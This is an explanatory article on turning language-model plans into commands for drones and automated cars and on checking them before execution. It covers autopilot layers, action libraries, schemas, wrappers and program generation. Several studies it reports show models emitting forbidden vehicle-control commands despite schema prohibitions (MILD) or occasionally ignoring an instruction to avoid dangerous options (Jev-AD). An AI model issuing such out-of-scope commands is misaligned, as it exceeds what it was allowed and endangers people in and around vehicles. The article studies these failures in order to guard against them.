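# Turning language-model plans into commands for autonomous vehicles and drones, and checking them before execution

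## What lies between an instruction in words and a moving vehicle

A large language model (LLM, or "the model") is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer instructions in text. Since about 2022, researchers have used such models as planners for robots, including drones and automated cars. A person states a goal in ordinary words and the model proposes the steps. This person, the operator, may be a drone pilot, a mission commander or a car passenger. The appeal is that operators can say "inspect the north bridge and be back before the rain" without learning a programming language or how to use a mission-planning screen.

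A vehicle needs numerical commands. Several layers of control software lie between the operator's sentence and the current in a motor, and most of them predate language models. Much of the disagreement about LLM-directed vehicles is about which layer should receive the model's output and what should check that output before it gets there.

### Inside a drone

A drone's autopilot is the software that keeps it stable and carries out commands such as "fly to this point". PX4 and ArduPilot are two widely used open-source examples.

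The lowest layer consists of fast loops that keep the machine steady. A multicopter's rotors push only along the axis of its own body, so it must tilt before it can move sideways, as nrotella explains in *arducopter flight controllers*. Controlling its position therefore depends on controlling its attitude, or orientation, and autopilots nest one loop inside another. In PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, the position controller compares where the drone is with where it should be and outputs a target velocity. The velocity controller turns the error in velocity into an acceleration, which the software converts into a thrust and a tilt. The attitude controller uses the error in tilt to compute a target turning rate, and a last controller corrects the error in that rate. Several of these stages cap their output, so a distant target produces only the maximum permitted speed. A component called the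 mixer then splits the result into commands for individual motors.

In PX4, most motion-sensor drivers take 1,000 samples a second and publish 250 readings a second. The navigator, which carries out the steps of a mission in order, runs considerably slower because it doesn't need such high rates. On an ordinary drone, a person at a ground station chooses the mission that the navigator carries out. Software on a second onboard computer can also make that choice. PX4's *Companion Computers* describes this second computer as the place for computationally heavy programs, while the flight controller keeps the core flight and safety code.

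Messages between these parts commonly travel over MAVLink, a lightweight protocol for drones and ground stations. MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol* defines a mission as a numbered list of items, each with a command number, up to seven parameters and a coordinate frame. A waypoint beside an imaginary bridge might look like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command | 16 | Go to a waypoint |
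| Frame | Global, relative altitude | Measure height from the take-off point |
| Parameter 1 | 10 | Hold for 10 seconds |
| Parameter 2 | 5 | Count the point as reached within 5 metres |
| Parameter 3 | 0 | Radius for passing by the point |
| Parameter 4 | 90 | Face east |
| Parameter 5 | 515012345 | Latitude 51.5012345°, times 10⁷ |
| Parameter 6 | −1234567 | Longitude −0.1234567°, times 10⁷ |
| Parameter 7 | 40 | Altitude in metres |

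The format requires exact coordinates rather than a description such as "near the bridge", and one unit of the latitude field is about a centimetre on the ground. Small mistakes matter. If the frame measures altitude from sea level and the site is 100 metres above it, an altitude of 40 metres puts the waypoint underground. A correct message can also have different effects on different aircraft. *Messages V2*, the drone maker Parrot's list of the commands its aircraft accept, marks a waypoint's hold time as ignored. A plan that relies on a ten-second hover for a sharp photograph would upload normally, but the drone would not pause.

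To upload a mission, the ground station sends the number of items, the drone requests them one at a time, and the drone then replies with an acceptance or an error code, such as one for lack of space. The old mission stays in place until the new one has arrived in full. During the flight, the drone reports each item it reaches. The same upload procedure also handles geofences, which are software-enforced boundaries that the vehicle may not cross. Depending on its settings, an autopilot may respond to a breach by reporting it, holding position or flying home. An acceptance confirms that the upload is complete, but not that the coordinates are those of the intended target, such as a bridge.

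### Inside an automated car

Cars have a similar stack, with more emphasis on the middle layers because they share the road with other people. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the conventional division: path planning finds a route, behaviour planning picks the next high-level action, and motion planning turns that action into a trajectory the car can physically follow. Behaviour planners often use probabilistic models because other road users' actions can't be predicted with certainty.

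Autoware, an open-source driving system, turns a route into a trajectory in stages. Its *Planning component design* describes the route as a series of lane identifiers from the map, which may leave open which of several parallel lanes to use. Behaviour modules decide on lane changes, stops and entries into intersections, and pass on a rough path with points about a metre apart. Motion modules refine this path into the target trajectory, which usually covers ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. That makes roughly a hundred points, each with a position, speed and acceleration. A separate validation stage checks the trajectory before the car follows it.

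At the next level down, Autoware's *Control component design* describes a controller that computes a tyre angle, a speed, an acceleration and a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A "vehicle command gate" limits abnormal values, such as a sudden swing of the steering, and an adapter uses lookup tables to convert the result into pedal positions for the particular car.

The behaviour layer is an attractive place to attach a language model because an instruction there, such as "change left", is short, and the software beneath it supplies all the numbers for the manoeuvre. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles*, use five behaviours: keep lane, change left, change right, accelerate and brake. In their example, a passenger's "I feel unsafe" becomes a left lane change, an acceleration and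 then lane keeping. Conventional planners compute each trajectory, and a controller turns it into steering and speed. *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (2026) limits the model to short sequences of directives such as LEFT, RIGHT and KEEP, with a driving style attached, on the grounds that trajectories straight from an LLM are impractical for reasons of precision, safety and timing. Based on the drone figures, a model that took one second to answer would miss 250 sensor readings.

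### Why a plan in prose will not run

Suppose the model answers the bridge request with "Fly to the north bridge, inspect it from both sides, and return before it starts raining." A human pilot could work from that, but an autopilot could not. "Inspect" has to become some combination of waypoints and camera commands, and the plan also needs a height, a speed and a distance from the structure. "The north bridge" needs coordinates, and the map may hold two candidates or none. "Before it starts raining" is a condition on the whole flight, and the vehicle can't act on it until someone supplies a forecast, a latest return time and a rule for turning back early. Roboticists call this work grounding, which means tying the words of a plan to actions the vehicle can perform and to things and places that exist.

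When the model fills these gaps itself, it can hallucinate, producing output that is fluent but false, such as a command the autopilot does not have or a bridge that does not exist. An invented coordinate has the same format as a correct one, including the seven decimal places.

Engineers put several kinds of ordinary software between the language model and the vehicle. A schema is a machine-readable description of the form that a valid plan or command must have. It can require every waypoint to have an altitude between 10 and 120 metres, but it would accept a waypoint at 40 metres on a bridge that the model hallucinated. A wrapper is a program that checks each command and can change it, refuse it or send it back. Autoware's command gate checks steering and speed commands in a similar but narrower way, whatever their source. Software-in-the-loop simulation, which PX4 supports, runs the real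 flight code on a desktop computer against a simulated vehicle. This can expose a mission that the autopilot handles badly, but only if the simulation includes the winds, wires or buildings that cause the problem.

### The household experiments of 2022

Early work on matching a language model's words to a machine's available actions used simulated households. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 and Codex, two early OpenAI models, on planning chores such as "make breakfast" in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions. Human raters judged 78% of the largest GPT-3 model's plans correct, compared with 70% of the plans that people had written in VirtualHome's restricted format. However, only 8% of the model's plans would run. Some steps had the wrong format, and others used words the simulator lacked ("microwave the chocolate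 milk") or an ambiguous verb ("open TV" for "switch on TV").

The remedy was to list every permitted combination of action and object, 47,522 in all, and replace each step the model wrote with the nearest entry. To measure nearness, a second language model converted each phrase into a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for its meaning. If f(a) is the vector of the model's phrase and f(b) that of a permitted action, their similarity is

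C(a, b) = f(a)·f(b) / (‖f(a)‖ ‖f(b)‖),

the cosine of the angle between them. The program sampled several candidate phrases for each step and ranked the matches by this similarity plus a weighted term for how probable the planning model found the phrase. It then added the winning action to the prompt, so that later steps followed from something the simulator could do. If no match scored above a threshold, the plan ended there.

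Matching each step to a list of permitted actions raised the share of executable plans from 18% to 79% for Codex and from 8% to 73% for the largest GPT-3, but correctness fell from 65% to 55% and from 78% to 66%, respectively. The main causes were that the matching handled compound steps badly ("brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" has no single counterpart) and that some plans stopped early because the simulator had no action close enough to what the task required. I expect this loss of correctness to matter more when flying a drone than in a simulated kitchen.

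A permitted action can still refer to an object that isn't present. Gramopadhye and Szafir (2022), in *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, give the example of a model that answers "clean the room" with "call cleaning agency on phone", which a robot with no phone cannot do. Their system also matched the objects in each step to objects in the scene. When several objects had the same name, it favoured those near the last one used, and it penalised repetition so that a robot setting a table would not keep placing the same cup. Executability rose by 310% and correctness by 147% relative to the method of Huang and colleagues. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because executability here was the percentage of steps that ran, but the gain from telling the planner what is in the room is still large.

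### How far the practice has spread

Language models have not got very far in controlling drones outside research. Chen, Que and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects*, searched 997 papers and 1,509 GitHub projects on drones and language models, kept 74 and 56 of them for analysis, and surveyed 52 drone developers in 15 countries. Of the 52 developers, 21 had started a project that used an LLM with a drone. Four had fully deployed it, which is 19% of those 21, the figure the paper reports, and about 8% of everyone surveyed. The other 17 were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Fewer than 7% of the people invited replied, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most, so the true share may well be lower.

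Of the 31 developers who had not started, 55% said existing technology already met their needs, 52% said current models did not perform well enough, and 45% cited security risks. Fewer cited lack of expertise, computing costs or a shortage of training data.

Respondents were even more wary of direct control. Asked which arrangements they would use, 83% of all respondents chose an onboard model that helps with planning and leaves flight commands to the autopilot, while 27% chose one that issues control commands itself. One developer wrote that "AI should never be put in direct control of a uav." In 71% of the GitHub projects, the model generates control logic or commands. The surveyed developers rated the maturity of this task at 2.51 out of 5, the second lowest of nine. The two findings are compatible, since a model can write a flight script on the ground without being in the control loop,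 but they suggest that people most like to build things they don't yet trust.

Models have improved considerably since that survey, but work from 2026 still reports obstacles to putting them on aircraft. In *zero-shot* tests, where models fly missions without special training, they behaved usefully in simulation, but *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) calls them far from directly deployable on real drones. They need so much computing power that they typically run in the cloud, which causes delays and makes the drone depend on a radio link. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) adds that drones differ in their interfaces, that models lose track of long tasks, and that the same input can produce different commands on different runs, which complicates testing. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fleet dispatch, gives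 the model the job of turning words into structured tasks and leaves physical feasibility to specialised software. Liu and colleagues note that voice systems in cars handle music, cabin temperature and navigation but offer little access to manoeuvres such as overtaking or pulling over.

Engineers have proposed four main ways to turn instructions in words into vehicle commands. The most conservative lets the language model choose only from an action library, a fixed set of tested actions with named parameters. In the second, the model writes a program, which engineers run in simulation before any vehicle executes it. The third offers stronger guarantees by translating the instruction into formal rules, so that software can check a plan against them mathematically. The fourth, and least conservative, removes most of the intermediate layers and trains a model to steer continuously from camera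 images and words as the scene changes.

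## Choosing from a fixed list of actions

A fixed list is attractive mainly because people can read all of it. If a drone accepts only twelve commands, an engineer can test each one and give every parameter a safe range before connecting a language model. Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella argue in *PEACE* (2026) that when a model writes a new program for each mission, someone has to establish that each program is safe.

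A short list also lets software examine every option before the vehicle takes one, which is impossible when the model can write any program. If a car can only change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on, a computer can estimate where each of those five options would lead over the next two seconds and compare the results at each decision.

A tested action can still be the wrong choice, as when a drone lands perfectly on the wrong roof. In the household experiments of 2022, matching steps to permitted actions made more plans executable but fewer correct. The result therefore depends heavily on how a system translates the operator's words into an action on the list.

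### From a sentence to a command list

To translate a request, the system splits it into pieces, gives each piece a semantic tag from a fixed set, looks up the tag in the action library and fills in the parameters that the library entry requires. Each parameter has a type, such as a distance in metres, a clock time or an object on the map, so ordinary code can reject "quite high" where the entry needs a number.

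Suppose a user tells a drone, "Inspect the north bridge for damage, keep away from people, and be back before the rain." Only the first part is an action. The other two are conditions on the whole flight, which a library of actions alone could not represent, so this hypothetical drone's library also contains standing rules.

| Piece | Tag | Parameters and types | Values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
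| "Inspect the north bridge for damage" | INSPECT (action) | Structure: map object. Purpose: damage or overview. Distance: 10–50 m | Bridge B-17; damage; 15 m by default |
| "keep away from people" | KEEP_CLEAR (rule) | Class: person, vehicle or animal. Distance: 10–100 m | Person; 30 m by default |
| "be back before the rain" | RETURN_BY (rule) | Latest landing: clock time | 15:20 |

The model only chooses three tags and picks out the words that fill or determine their parameters. The operator's sentence contains no numbers, so every number comes from another source. The map supplies the location anchor, which is the map object that "the north bridge" refers to. It also shows that the bridge is 60 metres long and 10 metres wide and runs north to south, with its deck 40 metres above the take-off point. A forecast gives rain from 15:40, and the library subtracts a 20-minute margin from that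 time. If the map held two north bridges, the lookup would return both and the system would have to prompt the operator to choose one.

Library code then combines the entries, and one of the rules changes the action. At 15 metres from the bridge, the drone would be too close to anyone walking across it, so the code uses the larger distance and keeps the drone 30 metres from each side, or 35 metres from the centreline. The photographs lose detail as a result. An operator looking for hairline cracks might have preferred to wait for an empty bridge and fly closer, but the sentence doesn't include that preference.

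| Step | Command | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Set rule | Back away if the camera detects a person within 30 m |
| 2 | Set rule | Land by 15:20, turning back early if necessary |
| 3 | Take off and fly out | At 75 m, to the west side of the bridge |
| 4 | Photograph | 35 m west of the south end, altitude 40 m, facing east |
| 5 | Photograph | 35 m west of the middle, altitude 40 m, facing east |
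| 6 | Photograph | 35 m west of the north end, altitude 40 m, facing east |
| 7 | Climb and cross | At 75 m, to the east side |
| 8 | Photograph | 35 m east of the north end, altitude 40 m, facing west |
| 9 | Photograph | 35 m east of the middle, altitude 40 m, facing west |
| 10 | Photograph | 35 m east of the south end, altitude 40 m, facing west |
| 11 | Climb and return | At 75 m, to the take-off point |
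| 12 | Land | Take-off point |

Step 7 shows the benefit of using a tested action. At 40 metres, the direct route from one side to the other goes through the deck. A model writing its own waypoints would have to avoid the deck on every mission, whereas the engineer who writes the INSPECT entry can solve the problem once. Code then converts each photograph into a camera command and a waypoint with exact latitude and longitude, like the one in the previous section. The tags aren't enough to determine whether the battery and the wind allow the flight, so that needs separate checks.

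### How systems assign the tag

Like the household experiments, *Dobby* (Stark, Chun and colleagues, 2023) matched phrases to actions by meaning, this time on a tour-guide robot. The prompt listed the titles of the robot's actions, and GPT-4 returned a plan as a list of phrases. Because those phrases could contain any text, a program compared each one with every title, using the same cosine measure, and chose the closest title. If the best match fell below a threshold, the program sent the model an error message and prompted it again. After repeated failures, it sent a message that the robot could not do the task, so that the model could explain this to the user.

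Dobby also checked the order of the steps. Each action had preconditions (what must be true before it starts) and postconditions (what will be true afterwards). In one example, the model planned to pick up an apple and then a Coke, although the robot could hold only one thing at a time. The program skipped each action whose preconditions weren't yet met and came back to it later, so the robot delivered the apple before picking up the Coke.

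Twenty-two people toured a laboratory with Dobby, and all preferred it to a robot with scripted speech. But Stark and colleagues were studying conversation and did not report how often the matching chose the right action. Similarity is a weak basis for choosing a vehicle's actions because "land on the roof" and "land beside the roof" are close in wording, and probably in vector space, but are very different instructions to a drone.

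Fixed answers avoid that kind of approximate match. Lu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ReAL-AD*, gave a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, the view from a car's front camera and asked it to complete four lines:

- Direction: turn left, turn right or continue straight.
- Lane: keep lane, change left or change right.
- Speed: accelerate, decelerate or maintain speed.
- Emergency: emergency brake, park or no action.

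A text-search pattern extracts each answer, and a dictionary converts it into an index number. If an answer is missing or not on the list, the model has to try again. This guarantees four valid answers, but they may not make sense together. The check treats each answer separately, so it would accept all 3⁴ = 81 combinations, including "accelerate" with "emergency brake".

ReAL-AD also loses much of the benefit of a tested library, because its tags go into a neural network that generates the trajectory. A "keep lane" tag influences the path but doesn't guarantee that the car stays in its lane. Adding the tags to the base planner still lowered the collision rate of the planned paths from 0.21% to 0.16% on drives recorded in a simulator.

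Lu and colleagues also tried asking the model for a probability for every option instead of a single answer. Of their two measures, the collision rate worsened from 0.16% to 0.20%, while the average distance between the planned and recorded paths improved from 0.97 to 0.86 metres. They describe this mixed result as a decline in performance. In their closed-loop tests, where the car's actions affect what happens next, the system reused the tags of the most similar stored scene instead of having the model tag scenes live. The share of 220 simulated routes that the car completed without a violation rose from 10.00% to 11.36%, a gain of three routes. These tests are therefore weak evidence about tagging unfamiliar scenes.

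A schema can also restrict more complex outputs. In *MILD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed an in-car assistant whose output must contain an objective, the constraints it consulted and a short list of actions. An action can be a driving suggestion, a message to the driver, or a change to the climate control or cabin lighting. Each action needs parameters, a reason and supporting evidence. Any throttle, brake or steering command invalidates the output.

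The models sometimes violated that prohibition even though it was written into the schema. On a dataset that pairs video of the driver with video of the road, the small model Llama-3.2-3B produced correctly formatted output 95% of the time without special training, but 12% of those outputs contained a forbidden control command. Training it to imitate reference answers reduced this to 8%. In a further stage, the model generated two candidates for each situation, a rule-based checker scored them, and training favoured the higher-scoring one. The score weighted safety and constraints at 0.5, evidence at 0.3 and structure at 0.2. This stage reduced the rate of forbidden commands to 1%.

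The other small model, Qwen3-4B, mostly failed at the format check before training, when only 0.1% of its outputs had the right format. After both training stages, all of them did, but 0.35% contained a forbidden command. Because outputs with forbidden commands can pass the format check, a wrapper also has to inspect what the fields contain. MILD refreshes its advice every two seconds, so at a rate of 1% the wrapper would have to stop about 18 forbidden commands an hour. Wang and colleagues tested the system only offline, and it advises the driver without controlling the car.

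The newest method, the *typed decision model*, generates no text. It takes a description of a situation and a set of questions with fixed answers, and returns a probability for each answer. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an early review of the evidence, the probabilities are meant for other software, which can accept a clear answer and defer on a doubtful one. TypeSafe AI released the first such model, Jev, in September 2026.

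Jev's internals are not public, but Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, describe how open-source versions work. The model computes a score zᵢ for each of k options and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / (exp(z₁/τ) + … + exp(z_k/τ)),

where the constant τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the highest score. There is nothing to parse, and an answer outside the list is impossible. The price is that the probabilities always add up to one, even when none of the options fits.

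### A simulated car with five actions

The most detailed test of choosing from a list is in *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026). Its system, Jev-AD, drives a simulated car and responds to passenger requests such as "I'm late for a meeting, please get me there quickly." Every half second, it chooses one of five actions: change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, speed up, slow down, or keep the current lane and target speed.

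When the passenger speaks, Jev first answers four questions about the command.

| Question | Form of answer | What the code does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it explicitly ask to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law? | Probability of yes | Refuses at 0.8 or above; holds the command for clarification from 0.2 up to 0.8 |
| Is it unrelated to driving? | Probability of yes | Ignores the command at 0.5 or above |
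| How aggressively should the car drive? | Score from 0 (stop) to 4 (as fast as possible) | Sets the driving style |
| Which manoeuvre does it request? | None, stop, change left, change right, or let a merging vehicle in | Sets the manoeuvre |

If the command passes, the driving step receives the original words and a standard version such as "assertive: drive somewhat faster than traffic". If the code declines the command, the driving step never receives its text. The thresholds are cautious enough that the car would ask about a command that Jev rates as 75% likely to be harmless. In the simulation, nobody answered these questions and the car didn't carry out the commands that prompted them, so the experiments didn't test how well asking would work.

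Qu and colleagues tried the four questions on 138 commands in English and Chinese. Jev blocked all 23 unsafe commands and none of the 105 safe ones. It held 30% of the ten borderline commands for clarification and refused none. It identified the manoeuvre correctly 98.9% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-6-luna and GPT-4o-mini. Jev answered in 0.14 seconds, while GPT-6-luna took 1.49 seconds and blocked 4.1% of the safe commands. These results are good, but the test was small. Even if the 23 unsafe commands were a random sample of those passengers might give, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12%. The test also did not include passengers who deliberately disguise a dangerous request.

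In driving tests with 24 scored commands, the car did what the passenger wanted in 93% of trials. A request to speed up, for example, counted as successful only if it changed the average speed by at least 2 metres per second. In most failures, the car changed speed too little or almost stopped when asked to slow down.

On the first ten scenes, replacing the classified command with the passenger's raw words lowered the success rate from 90% to 65%, with most of the drop on paraphrases and Chinese commands. This is strong evidence that adding a tag helps, at least with this model. It doesn't show that the raw words can be discarded, because the full system passes them on too.

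The other half of Jev-AD evaluates each available action. A small language model trained on driving data predicts how up to nine vehicles will move over the next two seconds if the car takes that action. Code then calculates whether the car would collide, its final lane and speed, and the time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A 12-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a time of 1.2 seconds, and the code labels anything below 1.5 seconds DANGER. Jev receives a short phrase about each action instead of coordinates, with an instruction to avoid COLLISION and DANGER if a safe option exists and otherwise to choose what best suits the passenger.

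In one replayed case, the passenger asked to move left while another car was approaching in the lane to the left at 18 metres per second. Without the forecasts, Jev changed lanes at once and collided 0.95 seconds later. With them, it waited 1.5 seconds before moving left.

Qu and colleagues ran 500 simulated trials on a highway merge and 500 more in traffic replayed from recordings of two California freeways. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a collision.

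| Forecast of other vehicles | Simulated merge | Replayed traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None; Jev reads a description of the scene | 26.0% | 48.2% |
| Constant speed and heading | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Trained language model | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Copy of the simulator, unavailable to a real car | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Almost all the improvement comes from having any forecast of the consequences. The simplest possible forecast, in which every other vehicle keeps its speed and heading, does about as well as the trained model, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error. The comparison with no forecast slightly favors the forecasts, because they also use information that the other automated car shares and the scene description lacks, but this could hardly explain a tenfold reduction.

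The car followed the passenger's requests more reliably with the trained predictor than with a constant-speed forecast, which assumes that the driver behind won't brake and so often makes slowing down look dangerous. When the passenger asked it to stop, the car did so in all 100 trials with the trained predictor and in 90 of 100 with the constant-speed forecast. In replayed traffic, it took 1.8 seconds to stop with the trained predictor and 3.4 seconds with the constant-speed forecast.

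The forecasts also helped other models. GPT-6-luna collided in only 0.6% of the merge trials, fewer than Jev, but took 2.2 seconds per decision when the car needed one every half second. The simulation paused while it answered. GPT-4o-mini collided in 2.2% of the trials but usually did not stop when asked. Jev-AD took about a quarter of a second per decision, including the forecast.

In eight of Jev-AD's 12 collisions on the merge, the car was trapped near the end of the ramp, and for several decisions in a row the list had no option that the forecasts marked as safe. Jev followed the instruction to avoid dangerous options in 98.7% of the decisions where a safe one existed, and only one collision followed a choice that broke it. Because Jev can still break the instruction, a deployed system should also have code that removes the dangerous options, which Qu and colleagues say would be easy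 to add.

A real road would be much harder. Jev-AD received the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator, without the errors of cameras and radar. It looked two seconds ahead, drove only on merges, roundabouts and freeways, and left the steering and pedals to the simulator. The recorded drivers could react to it only within their own lanes. The predictor doesn't estimate its uncertainty, and Jev is a commercial service whose behaviour may change between versions.

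### A drone mission in a single call

Unlike Jev-AD, PEACE, the drone planner from Uysal and colleagues, queries the model once, at the start, for the whole mission. The model receives the operator's request, the drone's state and a list of objects that the camera has located. It returns a short explanation and an ordered list of calls to a fixed set of tools. For example, "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters" becomes takeoff(5), forward(3). Ordinary software carries out the calls in order on a PX4 drone and queries the model again only if a call fails, up to a limited number of times.

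This keeps slow and unpredictable answers from the model out of the flight, and it leaves a log of what the model planned and what the drone did. But the plan can become outdated after the model writes it. If a person moves after the model has located them, the drone flies to the old position, and PEACE reacts only if a tool call fails.

A separate layer checks each movement against an altitude band and a geofence around the take-off point. If a movement would cross the geofence, the layer aborts it and reports the failure for replanning. If an altitude is out of range, the layer clamps it to the nearest permitted value.

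Clamping keeps the mission going, but it can make a command more dangerous. Suppose the altitude limit is 50 metres and the operator asks the drone to pass over a 60-metre mast at 80 metres. The clamped command sends the drone towards the mast at an altitude of 50 metres. The check has no information about the mast, so it would approve the change. Refusing the command and asking the operator would be safer when the requested altitude was chosen to clear an obstacle.

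Uysal and colleagues ran PEACE in simulation on 108 requests, which covered take-off and landing, relative movement, altitude, waypoints, geometric paths, object search, navigation to objects, multi-step missions and attempted safety violations. They describe the experiments as preliminary and give no success rates, but they report that plans were most reliable when the request, unlike the bridge request, contained numbers that matched a tool's parameters, as in "Fly to position x=3, y=4, z=3".

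Three kinds of failure recurred. The model sometimes wrote a plan that broke the schema or a mission rule, which the checks caught. The camera sometimes failed to find the requested object or gave only an uncertain location for it, and a long run of such observations led to useless plans. Finally, the whole mission could fail when the safety layer correctly refused a movement. In multi-step missions, an undetected failure in one step could also ruin later steps.

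### Requests that the list does not fit

A fixed list works well when it includes the action the operator wants. If it doesn't, the system may choose the nearest entry anyway. *JevBench* (2026), a set of consistency tests for typed decision models, says that a choice question "forces an answer among its options". Suppose an operator says "drop the rope to the man in the water" and the drone's library contains only INSPECT, FOLLOW and LAND. The model might give FOLLOW a probability of 0.7. This means only that FOLLOW seems to fit better than INSPECT or LAND, not that the operator probably wants the drone to follow the man.

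An early design for combat drones shows how a fixed list could lead a drone to take the wrong action. In *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework*, Shi, Li and colleagues gave simulated drones eight preloaded policies. The prompt tells the model to return only the number of the policy that best matches the pilot's order, and there is no option for "none of these". The list also has no policy for holding position, so a drone told to wait would do something else. If it searched for targets instead, its next policy by default would be to launch a missile, although it would need the pilot's authorisation before firing. Shi and colleagues report one successful demonstration, in which the orders were worded much like the policy descriptions, and give no accuracy figures.

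The obvious remedy is a "none of these" tag that makes the system ask or refuse. It is very easy to add, and any action library for a vehicle should have one. Jev-AD includes "none" among its manoeuvres, and Dobby's similarity threshold served much the same purpose.

How well a model will use such a tag is less certain, because models may pay more attention to a tag's name than to its definition. Azizi and colleagues tested four open models with Jev's interface, though not Jev itself, on invented customer-support rules that appeared only in the definitions of the options. Renaming the options from meaningful words such as "escalate" and "hold" to A and B raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. One of the four models was unaffected because its input left the names out. Adding the names reduced its accuracy from 85% to 23% on cases where the name contradicted the definition. The models' confidence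 scores didn't help identify errors in these cases, because they tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

For the bridge drone, a definition such as "INSPECT: structures only, never people" may therefore have little effect on a request to "inspect the crowd". A typed parameter is more dependable. If the entry accepts only a structure from the map, code will reject a crowd however the model interprets the definition. Azizi and colleagues also suggest quickly testing the model by asking it the same question twice with different option names and checking whether the probabilities change.

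Overlapping tags can also keep suitable actions below a threshold. "Take a look at the bridge" fits both INSPECT and PHOTOGRAPH, which must share the available probability, so both may miss a threshold that either would pass alone. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) finds that Jev and similar models divide the probability unevenly between correct answers. It also cites a study in which Jev gave unequal probabilities to the six faces of a fair die, and another in which Jev's yes/no probabilities ranked cases well but a cut-off of 0.5 suited them poorly. Jev-AD uses that cut-off to decide whether a command is unrelated to driving and whether a lane change is complete. Developers would do better to set such thresholds from tests on their own commands.

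Losing a qualifier may be worse than choosing the wrong tag, because nothing looks wrong afterwards. "Inspect the bridge unless someone is fishing under it" can become INSPECT with the correct bridge but without the condition, and this command is valid and passes every check on its form. Jev-AD reduces this risk by keeping the passenger's own words next to the tag, and it succeeded in 97.5% of trials with negated commands. However, these commands were simple, such as "Don't drive too fast", and a trial counted as a success if the car avoided doing what the words literally suggested. The typed models that Azizi and colleagues tested did not register the negation in yes/no questions at all.

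Extra parameters can preserve some qualifiers. INSPECT could have a "skip if" field that accepts anything the camera can detect, including a person below the bridge. The system could also check that every phrase in the request appears in a tag or parameter, and ask the operator about any that don't. Both remedies work only if someone has foreseen that kind of condition. Handling "unless" and "until" in general requires a language that can express logic, which an action library doesn't provide.

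A few basic actions can be combined into many missions, which is the usual reply to the last objection, that engineers must code every use in advance. In *AerialClaw*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) separate "hard skills", such as take-off, waypoint flight, object detection and return, from "soft skills", which are written descriptions of procedures like searching an area or inspecting a facility. The model reads the relevant description and chooses one hard skill at a time, and software checks the skill and its parameters before the drone acts. An operator can therefore add a new kind of inspection by editing a text document. The system can also turn lessons from past missions into new soft skills. Li and colleagues demonstrate this in simulation but give no success rates.

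Combining actions into sequences weakens the original argument for a fixed list, because engineers can test every action but not every sequence. AerialClaw's description names seven hard skills, which allow about 282 million different ten-step sequences. Preconditions and postconditions like Dobby's help, because code can use them to check a sequence that nobody has tried. That check is reliable only if the actions achieve their postconditions in flight. For example, if the photograph action reports success with the lens cap on, the drone will visit all six positions and return with six black pictures.

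## Writing a program and testing it in simulation

It would help the drone with the lens cap on to have an instruction to land and tell the operator if the first picture is black. A program can include this condition, which a plain list of actions can't express. It can also repeat steps in a loop and respond to events, for example by ending a search when the camera detects the missing person.

In the second approach, the model writes a short program for each mission. The program usually calls tested functions like those in an action library, such as taking off or flying to a point, but the model decides how to connect them. Uysal and colleagues object that someone has to validate every new program. The usual answer is to run each program in a simulator first.

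### Early programs for robots and drones

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) at Google made the original case for this approach in *Code as Policies*. They argued that a robot with a fixed list of skills might be able to "put the apple down on the orange" but would need a new skill to put the apple down "when you see the orange". They showed OpenAI's Codex a few commands with matching Python code, and it wrote programs for new commands. For "Move rightwards until you see the apple", it wrote a loop that starts with `while not detect_object("apple")` and keeps the robot moving sideways at a speed of 0.1. For "do it again but faster, to the left, and with a banana", it changed the program to reverse the direction, double the speed and look for a banana. The command didn't specify how much faster to go, so the doubling was the model's choice.

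On simulated tabletop tasks with unfamiliar instructions and objects, the programs completed 80% of the long tasks, compared with 64% for a model that planned in words. The programs also completed 62% of the tasks that needed geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. The model that planned in words could not attempt those tasks.

Before running a program, the software checked that it imported no libraries, used no special variables and did not call two Python functions that run arbitrary text as code. These checks protect the computer, but they would not reject a program that drives the robot's arm into the table. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumes every instruction is feasible and that they could not tell in advance whether a program would be correct.

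The next well-known system for drones tackled waiting time. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *TypeFly*, found that GPT-4 took over a thousand times longer to write a token (a word or part of one) than to read one. They designed a compact language called MiniSpec, in which this line turns the drone in eight steps of 45 degrees until the camera finds an object:

`8{?iv($1)==True{->True}tc(45)}->False`

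The MiniSpec version takes 18 tokens, and the Python version takes 41. Such compact code is hard for people to check. The paper presents the two versions as equivalent, but the MiniSpec version turns the drone clockwise and the Python version turns it anticlockwise. This difference would matter a great deal in a flight along a wall, though it doesn't affect a full circle.

MiniSpec has safety advantages over Python because its programs can call only the listed skills and every loop has a fixed maximum count, so no program can run forever. In an office, the drone completed ten of eleven tasks on every attempt. It completed the other task, flying to an apple behind a chair, in seven of ten attempts.

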